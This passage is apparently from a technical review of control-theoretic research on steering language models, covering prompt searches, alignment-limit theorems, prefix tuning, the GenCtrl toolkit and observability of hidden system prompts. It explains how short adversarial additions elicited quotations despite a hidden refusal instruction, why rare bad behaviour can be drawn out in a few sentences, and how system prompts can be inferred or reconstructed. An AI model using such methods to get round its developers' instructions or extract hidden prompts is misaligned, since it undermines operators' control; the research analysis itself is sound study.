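These prompts are also fragile. Removing a single token brought the success rate below 20%, and removing the punctuation brought it below 3%. In control terms, the targets are reachable in open loop but not robustly, since the input works only if it arrives unchanged. This may not matter to an attacker who can paste a string into a chat window, but it is a serious defect for someone who wants dependable control over a product, where other software may add or trim text around the prompt.

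The number of prompt tokens needed to produce a target varies greatly with what the model has stored. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) searched for the shortest prompt that elicits a given string exactly, mainly using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia-1.4B produced almost half of a set of famous quotations from prompts shorter than the quotation. These memorized quotations resemble the states that an unstable system can reach with little control input. The search found no prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, as expected from the counting argument, or for any of the news sentences published after the models' training. The counting argument does not explain the news result, because real sentences are such a small fraction of all strings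 that short prompts could in principle cover them.

In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues used a hidden instruction to tell Llama 2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations. The model refused when asked for one normally. But the search still found a short addition to the request that produced the quotation, and this addition was nearly the same length in tokens as the one needed without the instruction.

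## Which meanings and behaviours prompts can reach in theory

The targets in the prompt searches were exact tokens. Soatto and colleagues instead built a theory of controllability in which the targets are meanings, each of which can be worded in many ways. Other theorists have chosen as targets behaviours such as toxicity, or whole tasks such as sorting a list.

### Meanings as targets

In this theory, a function φ turns every complete sentence into a vector, and a classifier sorts the vectors into classes. Each class is a *meaning*, and sentences in the same class are equivalent. If φ separates only toxic sentences from harmless ones, there are two meanings. A finer φ might put "The shop is shut" and "The store is closed" together and keep almost everything else apart. The choice of φ must rest on something outside the text, and Soatto and colleagues use people's ratings or rankings of sentences.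 If the raters disagree about what is toxic, "toxic" has no firm meaning in the theory.

A sentence counts as *meaningful* if someone could assemble it by cutting, joining and completing pieces of text from the internet. This excludes only gibberish, so a meaningful sentence need not be true or sensible.

Soatto and colleagues call a model *well-trained* if, for some threshold θ above zero, every sentence it produces with probability at least θ is meaningful. They claim that such a model can reach every meaningful sentence with nonzero probability, but this doesn't follow from the definition, which restricts only what the model says often and doesn't require it to be able to produce every meaningful sentence. The definition is also too easy to satisfy, because if θ is higher than the probability of the most likely sentence, no sentence has to be meaningful. The claim still holds, because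 random sampling gives every text some probability.

*Controllability* is the stronger property that, for every meaningful target, some starting input leads to it with probability close to one. This is very demanding for exact sentences, because each input can make at most one sentence more likely than not. The number of controllable sentences therefore cannot exceed the number of inputs. Meanings are easier targets because the probabilities of all the sentences that express a meaning add up. If a prompt leads to five different apologies with probability 0.19 each, no single sentence is close to certain, but the probability of an apology is 0.95.

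### A necessary and a sufficient condition

The theorems are about tokens. A user and a model take turns adding one token each to a window of C tokens, with no sampling noise. The last ℓ tokens of the window are controllable if, from every starting window, the user can choose a sequence of tokens that brings them to any desired values.

The necessary condition follows from the final round. Each round moves the window on by two tokens, so ℓ − 2 of the desired tokens must already be at its end, and the model must add the right token after them. Only the text before those tokens can still vary. Control therefore requires that, for any choice of those ℓ − 2 tokens, the map from the earlier text to the model's next token is surjective.

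This condition closely resembles the one Bhargava and colleagues tested on Wikipedia texts. Their failed searches do not refute it, but a single token that the output layer can never rank first would. Grivas and colleagues found such tokens in 13 translation models, so the condition can fail in trained networks.

The sufficient condition is that, with the rest of the window fixed, the map from one of the user's earlier tokens to the model's next token is a bijection. This earlier token is at position C − ℓ + 2 if ℓ is even and C − ℓ + 1 if ℓ is odd. Each choice of it then leads to a different next token, and every possible next token can be reached. The idea is that the user can dictate each of the model's tokens by choosing an earlier token.

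For ℓ = 2 this works. The user writes the token that makes the model produce the first desired token, then adds the second. For ℓ = 4, however, the theorem is false as stated, as a small example shows. Let the tokens be the digits 0 to 9, let the window be x₁, …, x₆, and let the model's next token be x₅ + x₆ − x₄ modulo 10. Varying x₄ through all ten digits while the others stay fixed produces all ten outputs, so the condition holds. But if x₄ and x₅ are equal initially, the model repeats x₆, the user's latest token. In the next window, that token and its copy are at positions 4 and 5, so the model repeats the user's next token too, and this continues forever. The user can never make the last four tokens 1, 2, 3, 4, because the model would have to follow 2 with 3. The published proof fails in such cases because it solves two equations one at a time, although each contains both unknowns.

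Real models are also unlikely to satisfy the condition. Petrov, Torr and Bibi report in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that LLaMA-7B gives only 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens. Some tokens must therefore share a completion, and hence a next token, so the map is not one-to-one even for single-token prompts.

### The postulate about meanings

Soatto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a chatbot is controllable on the space of meanings. They base this on a postulate that a well-trained model acts on meanings as "effectively a bijection", where "effectively" means that, with high probability, prompt engineering can invert the map within a finite context. This almost assumes the conclusion, because it already grants that someone can find a prompt leading to each target meaning. The theorem also uses a bijection on single tokens, which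 a bijection on meanings would not supply.

The one-to-one half of the postulate is also doubtful, because it implies that all sentences leading to the same target have the same meaning. "What is two plus two?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" both lead to "Four", but no ordinary reader would call them equivalent. One could choose φ so that questions with the same answer count as equivalent, but then the postulate would be true by definition and would be little help in understanding steering.

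Soatto and colleagues call the postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and consider a direct test infeasible. Their experiments instead test the assumption that a language model can serve as φ. Given pairs of answers to web questions, the fine-tuned model Alpaca-7B picked the answer that people preferred 68.9% of the time. Always giving the same label scored 57.3%, and a dedicated model scored 76.7%. These results give some support to the definition of meaning but none to the claim about reachability.

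Bhargava and colleagues object that the theory is hard to apply to real systems because it excludes nonsense. If meaningful prompts alone could reach every meaning, that result would still hold with nonsense prompts allowed, since they would only add to what a user can do. But a guarantee that some meaning is out of reach would fail, because an attacker can type gibberish, and the prompt searches show that gibberish can steer a model. Excluding nonsense from the targets is easier to defend, since hardly anybody wants to produce it.

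Cheng and colleagues object that the assumptions are impractical. This is fair for the bijection, which nobody can verify over all possible windows, but less fair for the necessary condition, which a single unreachable token is enough to refute. The paper they criticise defines controllability in the strict sense and gives a testable necessary condition for it, but does not establish that any actual chatbot is controllable.

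### Behaviours that keep some probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result that needs no such postulate. They score every sentence for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The readout is the average score of the model's next sentence. They then write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture,

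P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has entered a prompt. One can think of the components as two writers, one of whom the model is imitating. A prompt s changes the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after s = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. The weight of the ill-behaved component is then about 1% after two sentences, 50% after three, and 99% after four. At that point, the model continues the text almost exactly as that component would.

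The theorem makes two assumptions about P₋. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after every prompt. It must also be *β-distinguishable* from P₊, which means that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about

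(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

sentences. In the example, β is log 100, or about 4.6, and for ε = 0.1 the bound is 3.8, so four sentences are enough. Making the bad behaviour another million times rarer raises the requirement to only seven. Training that suppresses a behaviour without removing it therefore buys little protection, because the necessary prompt grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

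Other defences also lengthen the required prompt. If the developer samples n replies and shows the best-behaved one, the bound grows by log n / β, which is one extra sentence for n = 100 in the example. Under stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues also show that a developer's hidden instruction lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals enter the context and count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more than in a single message.

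According to the abstract, the theorem covers any behaviour with a finite probability, but the assumptions are narrower and require a *persistent* source of the behaviour to have a nonzero weight in the model. A model could insert an insult into 1% of its sentences at random, whatever the context, and no prompt would make the insults more frequent. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no persistently insulting component. Such a component would often produce long runs of insults, whereas the model produces n in a row with probability 0.01ⁿ. No fixed weight α above zero is small enough to reconcile the two for every n.

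Whether trained models contain such components is an empirical question, and nobody has a natural way to extract them. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it, and prompted the original model with them. The original's behaviour approached the copy's within a few sentences, close to the three they estimated from the fitted curves. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. These results fit the theory, but they come from a 2023 model, and the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for P₋.

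In the same experiments, the estimate of β was five times higher for the chat model than for the model before its alignment training. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, which would offset part of the protection.

Under the assumptions, this is a reachability result in the strict sense. The system is a given model, the input is a text of limited length, and the target is the set of all average scores below γ + ε. It is not a controllability result, because the targets lie at one end of the scale and the theorem gives the user no way to choose which harmful sentence the model produces. The calculation does not depend on the behaviour being bad, so a persistently polite component that is distinguishable from the rest would be just as easy to bring out.

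The mixture picture also suggests that a prompt can shift weight between components but can't add one that the model lacks. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) take this Bayesian view in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* and conclude that for some target tasks no optimal prompt exists and only changing the model's weights helps.

### One prompt for every user text

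A developer who writes a hidden instruction wants it to work for every message that users will later send. The target is therefore a function from user messages to replies. Reaching this target with one instruction is more demanding than controllability, which lets the operator choose a new input for each starting state.

A counting argument shows that prompts would have to be very long to reach every possible behaviour. Suppose that the user's message and the reply are each a single token from a vocabulary of V. There are Vⱽ possible functions from messages to replies but only Vᵏ prompts of k tokens, so k must be at least V for every function to have a prompt that selects it. For LLaMA-7B, that is at least 32,000 tokens, even with one-token messages and replies.

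Vectors offer more freedom than tokens. A *soft prompt* is a set of vectors that the developer chooses freely and places before the text in the first layer. A *prefix* adds such vectors in every layer. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can select any of the Vⱽ functions. The vector has V entries, each encoding the reply to one message, and the network looks up the entry for the message it receives, but models trained on ordinary text do not work this way.

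For a given trained model, Petrov and colleagues find a restriction inside each attention layer. Let t be the layer's output at some text position without a prefix. If that position gives a share a of its attention to a single prefix vector s, the output becomes

a·sV + (1 − a)·t,

where V is now the layer's value matrix. This is the same split into a prompt part and a text part that underlies the self-attention control theorem. If a position gave 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, and the prefix takes half of it, the two words are left with 30% and 20%. The ratio remains 3 to 2. The prefix can pull the output towards sV, but it cannot make the layer prefer the second word. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that determine the attention.

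Experiments on small transformers show what this may mean in practice. One model with a single attention layer had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on test sequences, while the best prefix that training found gave 0%. Another model had learned four tasks and performed one at random, so it was right about a quarter of the time on each. A prefix raised its accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a deeper model could combine two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred.

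The proof of the restriction covers only a single layer, not the failures on whole tasks. Like the self-attention control theorem, it does not extend to later layers, where attention between words can change. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, learned the counting task with 92% accuracy in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%. This suggests that prefixes are an inefficient way to teach new skills. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that fixed attention explains the weak performance of prefixes, because it finds that longer prefixes change the attention pattern more. It instead attributes the weakness to each prefix vector having to both attract attention and set the direction in which the layer's output changes.

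### Universality and its price

A few months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved what looks like the opposite. A single attention head with the right fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision by changing only the prefix. In his thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) specifies that the inputs to this head lie on a sphere and explains why the two results are compatible. The construction uses how the user's words attend to the prefix and does not change how they attend to each other.

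A simple example with two prefix vectors and inputs on a circle shows the mechanism. One vector has a key of length 3 pointing north and the value +1, and the other has a key of length 3 pointing south and the value −1. If an input of length 1 gives all its attention to these two vectors, the output is about 0.995 when the input points north, about −0.995 when it points south, and exactly 0 when it points east. Each prefix vector stores a value for inputs pointing in nearby directions. With more vectors and longer keys, the stored values can approximate any smooth function, much as a table with more entries can. For functions on sequences, Petrov and colleagues' construction needs a transformer whose depth grows linearly with the length of the sequence but does not depend on the precision of the approximation.

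These are not reachability results in the strict sense, because reachability concerns a given system, whereas the universality theorem states only that there are weights for which every function in a class has a suitable prefix. The theorem does not cover all weights. Petrov and colleagues point out that if a layer multiplies everything by zero, no prefix can recover the information.

Universality does not require training. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of functions, given a suitable soft prompt. Universality is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned, because almost all the information about the target function is in the prompt. Typing out the answer oneself is a poor test of steering for the same reason. The informative quantity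 is again how large the prompt and network must be, and Hsu and Lai derive a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the network.

Petrov's result may be impractical for real models. Petrov assumes exact arithmetic and inputs of any size, while actual transformers round their numbers and rescale the vectors between layers. Commercial chatbot users can send only tokens, so the counting limit fully applies to them. Petrov also leaves open whether training on internet text ever produces weights with the universal property.

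## Estimating from samples what a user can obtain

The results on meanings, mixtures and prefixes depend on assumptions about a model's internals, which outsiders can't check for a commercial chatbot. GenCtrl, a method that Cheng and colleagues released as an open-source toolkit in January 2026, avoids these assumptions by treating the model as a black box. It runs many dialogues, scores the replies, and uses the scores to estimate which values a user can obtain and how reliable that estimate is. The only requirement on the readout is that its values lie in a limited range, so the method also works for image generators.

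### A scripted user

The main experiment concerns the formality of a text. Each dialogue starts from an opening written by another model, Mistral-7B. These openings are the starting states and are unrelated to formality. A script then draws a random number and asks for a story with that level of formality, for example 31%. A separate neural network scores the story from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal). If the score misses the target, the script replies that the story was too formal or too informal and gives the requested and measured levels. A dialogue has at most five turns.

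The script is a feedback rule in the control theory sense, but a rigid one. The number in the first request and the scores determine every later message, so only that first number can be chosen freely. A person could depart from the script, for example by asking for 20% after noticing that the model overshoots. The experiment therefore measures what a user can obtain with this script, which may be much less than what a user can obtain with prompts in general.

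### How many dialogues one starting prompt needs

Cheng and colleagues allow a margin γ on continuous scores. A value is in the *γ-quantized reachable set* if some sequence of inputs brings the score within γ of it. They set γ to 0.1 for formality scores, which divides the scale into ten bins of that width.

Sampling, like a failed prompt search, cannot show that a bin is unreachable, so the method ignores rare outcomes. A bin counts as reachable from a starting prompt only if a randomly drawn dialogue ends in it with probability at least p. Let N be the number of bins and δ_R the accepted risk of error. According to the first theorem, m independent dialogues hit every bin that counts, with probability at least 1 − δ_R, if

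m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p)).

One dialogue misses a given bin that counts with probability at most 1 − p, so m dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to δ_R and solving for m gives the second term of the formula. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.05, this gives 104 dialogues. The proof does not depend on the model, the number of turns or the decoding method.

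Cheng and colleagues checked the theorem on Gemma3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution of formality scores, then ran the estimate 200 times. The 104 dialogues given by the formula were enough to reach the guaranteed confidence, but about 40 would have been enough, so in this case the formula gave roughly two and a half times the number needed.

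The estimate counts a value as reached if any measured score is within γ of it, even if no sample scored exactly that value. With γ = 0.1, a score of 0.5 covers the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and five scores at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole scale.

### How many starting prompts are enough

Nobody can test every conversation opening, so Cheng and colleagues don't require a target to be reachable from all of them. Their *α-controllable set* contains the bins that are reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the openings. With α = 0.1, the bin for a formality of 0.3 to 0.4 belongs to the set if the script can reach it from at least 90% of the openings. This definition shows which targets a user can rely on, whereas k-ε controllability gives a single success rate over all pairs of text and target.

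To estimate the set, the method draws k starting prompts, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the values that appear in all k sets. The second theorem states how large k must be:

k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α).

Here ε limits the error from bins that survive but do not belong to the α-controllable set. This error is the sum, over all such bins, of the fraction of starting prompts that reach each one. By the theorem, it stays below ε with probability at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ. If fewer than 90% of starting prompts reach a bin, it survives one draw with probability below 0.9 and k draws with probability below 0.9ᵏ. The proof derives the formula from this bound and Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε.

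With ten bins, p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0025)/log(0.9) = 56.9, so 57 starting prompts are needed. The confidences for the individual prompts multiply, so the overall confidence is sensitive to δ_R. At δ_R = 0.05 each prompt needs only 104 dialogues, but the overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. At δ_R = 0.0005 each prompt needs 194 dialogues, or 11,058 in total, and the overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9995⁵⁷, or about 92%. Cutting δ_R by a factor of 100 thus less than doubles the number of dialogues. The toolkit searches for the combination of δ_C and δ_R that needs the fewest dialogues. For an overall confidence of 95% on formality, Cheng and colleagues used 61 starting prompts with 204 dialogues each, or 12,444 in total.

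### Two gaps in the second theorem

The proof assumes that each estimated reachable set contains only bins that pass the threshold p, but the samples also hit bins just below it. Suppose a bin has probability 6% from half of the starting prompts and 4% from the other half. Only half of the prompts reach it under the definition, so it is far outside the α-controllable set. However, 194 dialogues have a 99.96% chance of hitting a bin of probability 4% at least once, so the bin is hit in all 57 draws about 99% of the time. The theorem allows such an error at most 8% of the time, so it is false as stated.

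Redefining "reached" repairs the result. A value now counts as reached from a starting prompt if a sample of m random dialogues comes within the margin of it, whatever its exact probability. A bin that a random starting prompt reaches less than 90% of the time then does survive with probability below 0.9ᵏ. The published proof also omits a factor for the number of bins, but the omission is harmless here. With ten bins and 57 prompts, the chance that any such bin survives is at most 10 × 0.9⁵⁷, or 2.5%. One can therefore trust the surviving bins in this slightly weaker sense.

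The discarded bins are a bigger problem, because they can include bins that belong to the α-controllable set. Cheng and colleagues state that the estimate never leaves out such a bin, but their own example contradicts this. They imagine four starting prompts and four sentence lengths, each reachable from three of the prompts, though not necessarily the same three. For α = 0.25, all four lengths belong to the set. But each length is missing from one prompt's reachable set, so the intersection of the four reachable sets contains none of them.

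With the experiments' settings, a value that 95% of starting prompts can reach belongs to the set, but the method keeps it only about 4% of the time, because a single failure among the 61 sampled prompts removes it. The method therefore tests something close to strict controllability, and "not controllable" may mean that the script failed from one starting prompt in 61. Reporting the fraction of starting prompts that reached each bin would be more informative and would use the same dialogues.

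### What the small models could do

Cheng and colleagues tested the models SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B, mostly with greedy decoding. In the *zero-shot* condition the first request contained only the instruction, and in the *five-shot* condition it also contained five examples, such as a sentence labelled 75% formal. Their main measure is *coverage*, the share of the target range that remains after the intersection.

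None of the three models covered the whole formality range zero-shot within five turns, although coverage grew from turn to turn. All three tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, and SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. For the first two models, examples helped more than feedback, since one turn with examples gave wider coverage than five turns without them. Feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more than examples did.

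The table gives the five-shot coverage Cheng and colleagues report after five turns, first with greedy decoding and then with random sampling.

| Target | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| formality from 0 to 1 | 0.57, then 0.68 | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 0.18, then 0.51 | 0.07, then 0.09 | 0.61, then 0.64 |
| text of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40, then 0.40 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0.80, then 0.80 |
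| an even or an odd number | 0.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 | 0.50, then 1.00 |

No model is best on every task. Qwen3-4B is perfect on numbers but very poor on word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

Cheng and colleagues report that SmolLM3-3B's average accuracy on even and odd numbers was high, so a user who wanted an even number would usually have got one. The model's coverage on this task was still zero, and The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* described that result as total failure. Coverage is based on the intersection, which includes only the outputs that can be reached from every starting prompt. With greedy decoding, the script allows only two dialogues per starting prompt, one asking for an even number and one for an odd number. Coverage is therefore zero if one of the 61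 starting prompts never leads to an even number and one never leads to an odd number.

The script gave the model feedback on how far it had missed the target, but the scores often jumped past the target instead of settling on it. In one dialogue with Qwen3-4B that went well, the target was 25.65%, the first reply scored 12.27%, and the second scored 25.24%. In another, the target was 96.31%, the reported scores for the five replies were all between 99.6% and 99.8%, and the last reply was identical to the second. Those scores are within the margin of 0.1, so the attempt counts towards coverage even though four rounds of feedback had almost no effect.

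Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, zero-shot. Larger models covered more of the formality range, but most of the gain in accuracy came among the smallest models. (The text of the paper gives five turns for this test, and a caption gives one.) Even the 14B model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, which is about the error from always writing at a formality of 0.5, whatever the request. Random scores would miss by 0.33. Five examples improved accuracy far more than additional weights did. With them, Qwen3-4B had a typical error of 0.09.

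### Reaching a value and getting it on request

Coverage measures whether any input leads to a given value. Cheng and colleagues use *calibration* to mean whether asking for a value produces it. They measure calibration by whether the score rises when the request rises (Spearman's rank correlation), whether it does so along a straight line (Pearson's correlation), and the average distance between request and score.

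Classical control theory has no counterpart to calibration. The cart's operator reaches (3, 1) with the inputs 3 and −2, and nobody expects those inputs to look like the target, because an operator who knows the system can compute them. Chatbot users usually don't know the system, so they type what they want and hope it works.

A model that writes at formality 1 − u whenever a user asks for u would have complete coverage and an average error of 0.5, which is worse than random. But a user who noticed the pattern could obtain any level v exactly by asking for 1 − v. A model that ignores the request and writes at a random level would also have complete coverage over enough dialogues, but a user could get a particular level from it only by trying repeatedly. Coverage does not distinguish these two models, but the correlation between requested and actual formality does (−1 for the first and about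 0 for the second).

The last row of the table may show this effect. Random sampling raised the coverage of even and odd numbers to 1.00 for all three models, while the match between request and answer got worse. More randomness spreads the answers over more values, which raises coverage. The paper also gives the same sample sizes for the random runs as for the greedy ones. Two dialogues per starting prompt are enough when decoding is greedy, but with random sampling the first theorem requires at least 72 for p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.05, so the theorem does not support these three coverage figures.

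The image generators are the clearest example of coverage without calibration. When asked for specific percentages of colour saturation, FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call the two models "theoretically controllable" in a caption, which makes sense for coverage, and call saturation "not controllable" in the main text, which makes sense for calibration.

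The object-count test used requests for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, for 80 kinds of object, and an object detector counted the results. For FLUX-s, the best of four models, the pattern was reversed, with a typical correlation above 0.9 between request and count but a typical error of 3.5 objects. Requests for a position, such as the top left, often failed because the models tended to put the object in the centre. The counting test used only an empty starting prompt, so it measures reachability from one state, not controllability.

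Larger language models show a similar gap between what they can produce and what they produce on request. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts to make them, for example, harder to read or less formal, and measured the distance between the requested and the actual change. The best of four attempts by Llama3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 of a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce accurate rewrites, but it did so rarely, and finding them took many attempts because each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

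Chang and colleagues also found that when they asked Llama3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well. In an experiment that measures only reading difficulty, this side effect would go undetected and the rewrite would count as a success.

### Inputs outside the sample

Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the chosen readout, starting prompts and input distribution. When they report a result for 90% of starting prompts, they mean 90% of neutral openings written by one model. They chose openings unrelated to the task partly because Wolf and colleagues had found that steering takes longer when the context conflicts with the goal. A user who wants an informal reply in the middle of a legal document may therefore have less success than the results suggest.

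For safety, the input distribution matters most. The paper's appendix describes how to test whether prompting can keep a model's toxicity score between 0 and 0.4. With eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ_R = 0.05, it recommends 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. The smaller number comes from taking one of the formula's two logarithms to base 10.

If enough samples contained no toxic replies, this would show, with the stated confidence, that the chosen distribution of requests leads to each toxic bin in fewer than one dialogue in 1,000. Toxic replies could still be reachable, and a service with a million such dialogues a day could produce hundreds of them daily. Attackers also do not draw their requests from that distribution. The gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found by search work, but they would practically never occur in a random sample of ordinary requests. Adding attack prompts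 to the distribution would extend the guarantee only to attacks from the same source.

GenCtrl can show that ordinary users can reliably get a good output. For someone building a product, this matters more than proof that a bad output is reachable, which the prompt searches by Bhargava and colleagues can provide.

The models were also small, and as The Decoder pointed out, the tests left out the large models that most people use. Those could easily be tested too, because the method needs no access to weights and the formality test takes at most 62,220 short replies. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the results so far. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), which shares an author with it, has since extended the approach. It describes four nested processes, with the dialogue outermost and, inside it,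 the generation of a reply, the passage through the layers and the mixing of information between tokens. It proposes a separate controller for each level, with its own kind of guarantee.

Finer or broader targets create a problem that is harder to avoid, because they need more bins and at most 20 bins can each have a probability of 5%. In the word-length test, a range of 8 letters in steps of 0.1 makes 80 bins. If the requests are spread evenly, a perfect model would end in each bin with a probability of only 1.25%. With p = 0.05 none of these bins counts, so the first theorem guarantees nothing about the perfect model. The number of dialogues is a smaller obstacle at a fixed p, since going from 10 to 100 bins raises it only from 194 to 238 per prompt at δ_R = 0.0005.

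The threshold p therefore has to shrink as the number of bins grows, so the number of dialogues grows slightly faster than the number of bins. Three attributes with ten bins each make 1,000 combinations. With p = 0.001 and δ_R = 0.0005, each starting prompt needs about 14,500 dialogues, and 57 prompts need more than 800,000. Cheng and colleagues expect real attributes to be correlated, which would reduce the number of combinations that occur. Where the full set would take too many dialogues, they suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe. This keeps N small, but unsafe replies are rare in a well-trained model, so p must be small too. For 95% confidence of detecting an unsafe outcome that occurs once in a million dialogues, a single starting prompt needs about 3.7 million dialogues.

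## Whether a model's internal state can be recovered from what is observed

Prompt searches and sampled dialogues measure what a user can make a model do, not what can be learned about its state from its outputs. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies observability to language models and distinguishes it from reconstructibility. A system is observable if its outputs determine the state it started in, and *reconstructible* if they determine the state it is in now. The system from the Purdue lecture notes that falls to zero by itself after two steps is reconstructible even without a sensor, because its state is always zero from then on, but its starting state remains unknown.

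### When the text is the state

Like Soatto and colleagues, Liu and colleagues define the state as a sliding window of c tokens. They prove in their first theorem that if the model is deterministic, the output determines the last t tokens of the window after t steps, and the whole window after c steps. For example, if the window holds three tokens and the model writes "the", "shop", "is", the window then contains exactly these words, whatever it contained before.

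The proof doesn't use the model's weights, so the theorem also holds for an untrained model. It establishes little more than that someone who has read the last c tokens knows what they are. The starting text cannot always be recovered from the model's answer, since many questions lead to the answer "Yes". Liu and colleagues call ordinary language models observable only when the prompt counts as part of the output, which is reasonable for a user who typed it.

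The theorem also concerns only the text. Anyone who has both the text and the weights can recompute the activations, but a customer of a commercial chatbot doesn't have the weights.

The second theorem states that some models that feed a vector back into themselves, instead of a token, are neither observable nor reconstructible. As worded, it contradicts the first theorem, which allows any deterministic rule for producing the next input and therefore covers vectors too. However, the proof also assumes that the user sees only a coarse version of the vector, a condition missing from the theorem's wording. For example, a model could keep a countdown in its vector and print "wait" until the countdown ends, and the user could not tell from the printed words how many steps remain.

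Some architectures, such as Mamba, summarize earlier text in a hidden state. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) defines an observability Gramian for Mamba's hidden state. Small eigenvalues of this Gramian correspond to parts of the state that have little effect on the output.

### Hidden prompts and indistinguishable states

Liu and colleagues represent a developer's hidden instruction, or *system prompt*, as an extra slot in front of the window. They distinguish four types of model by what this slot contains.

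For a given user prompt and visible reply, the *indistinguishable set* contains every internal trajectory that could have produced that reply. The trajectories differ because the hidden content differs. The model is observable for that prompt if every such set has only one member. *Worst-case observability*, written Q, is the size of the largest set. A user who wants to know the state would like Q to be 1, while a developer who wants to keep the instruction secret would like it to be large.

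Suppose there are four possible instructions, one of which tells the model to talk like a pirate. Asked "How are you?", the model answers "Arr, fine" under the pirate instruction and "Fine" under the other three. A user can identify the instruction from "Arr, fine", but "Fine" leaves three candidates, so Q is 3.

Liu and colleagues measured Q on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They used film-review sentences as user prompts, greedy decoding and up to 100 visible tokens. The table shows the largest indistinguishable set as a share of all trajectories they tried.

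| Type | Content of the hidden slot | Unknown to the user | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a fixed token | which token | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | a fixed vector that need not match any token | which vector | 70% | 15% |
| 3 | a mixture of the m tokens with the highest scores at the previous step | the number m | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | half the old content and half the newest mixture | the number m | more than one trajectory | more than one trajectory |

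None of the four types was observable. But the models are now of only historical interest, and the hidden prompts were much weaker than real ones. A single random token in front of a sentence often leaves the most probable continuation unchanged, whereas developers write long instructions to change the replies. Q also describes only the least informative reply. With 100 candidate tokens and a Q of 35, the other 65 tokens might each produce a unique reply.

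Identical output so far doesn't prove an identical internal state, because hidden content can leave the text unchanged for a while and alter it later. A hidden prompt that never changes the output would be harmless.

Unlike with the cart, the choice of inputs greatly affects observability for a language model. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find a user prompt that would make GPT-2 respond as differently as possible to different hidden tokens. With 1,000 candidate tokens, this prompt cut the largest indistinguishable set to about 1% of them, or roughly ten. It did better than every handwritten prompt they tried, but it was a freely chosen vector rather than text, so users can't type it into a chat window.

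An ordinary user can also start again with a different question, an option that Q leaves out. Each reply rules out the candidates inconsistent with it. A persistent user therefore cannot tell two instructions apart only if both lead to the same reply to every question the user asks.

Whether the state can be recovered also depends on what counts as the output. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) used the probabilities that a model assigns to all possible next tokens, which carry far more information than the one token that appears. A second model, trained to reconstruct the hidden prompt from these probabilities, often produced very similar text and sometimes the exact wording.

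### Recovering the text from the activations

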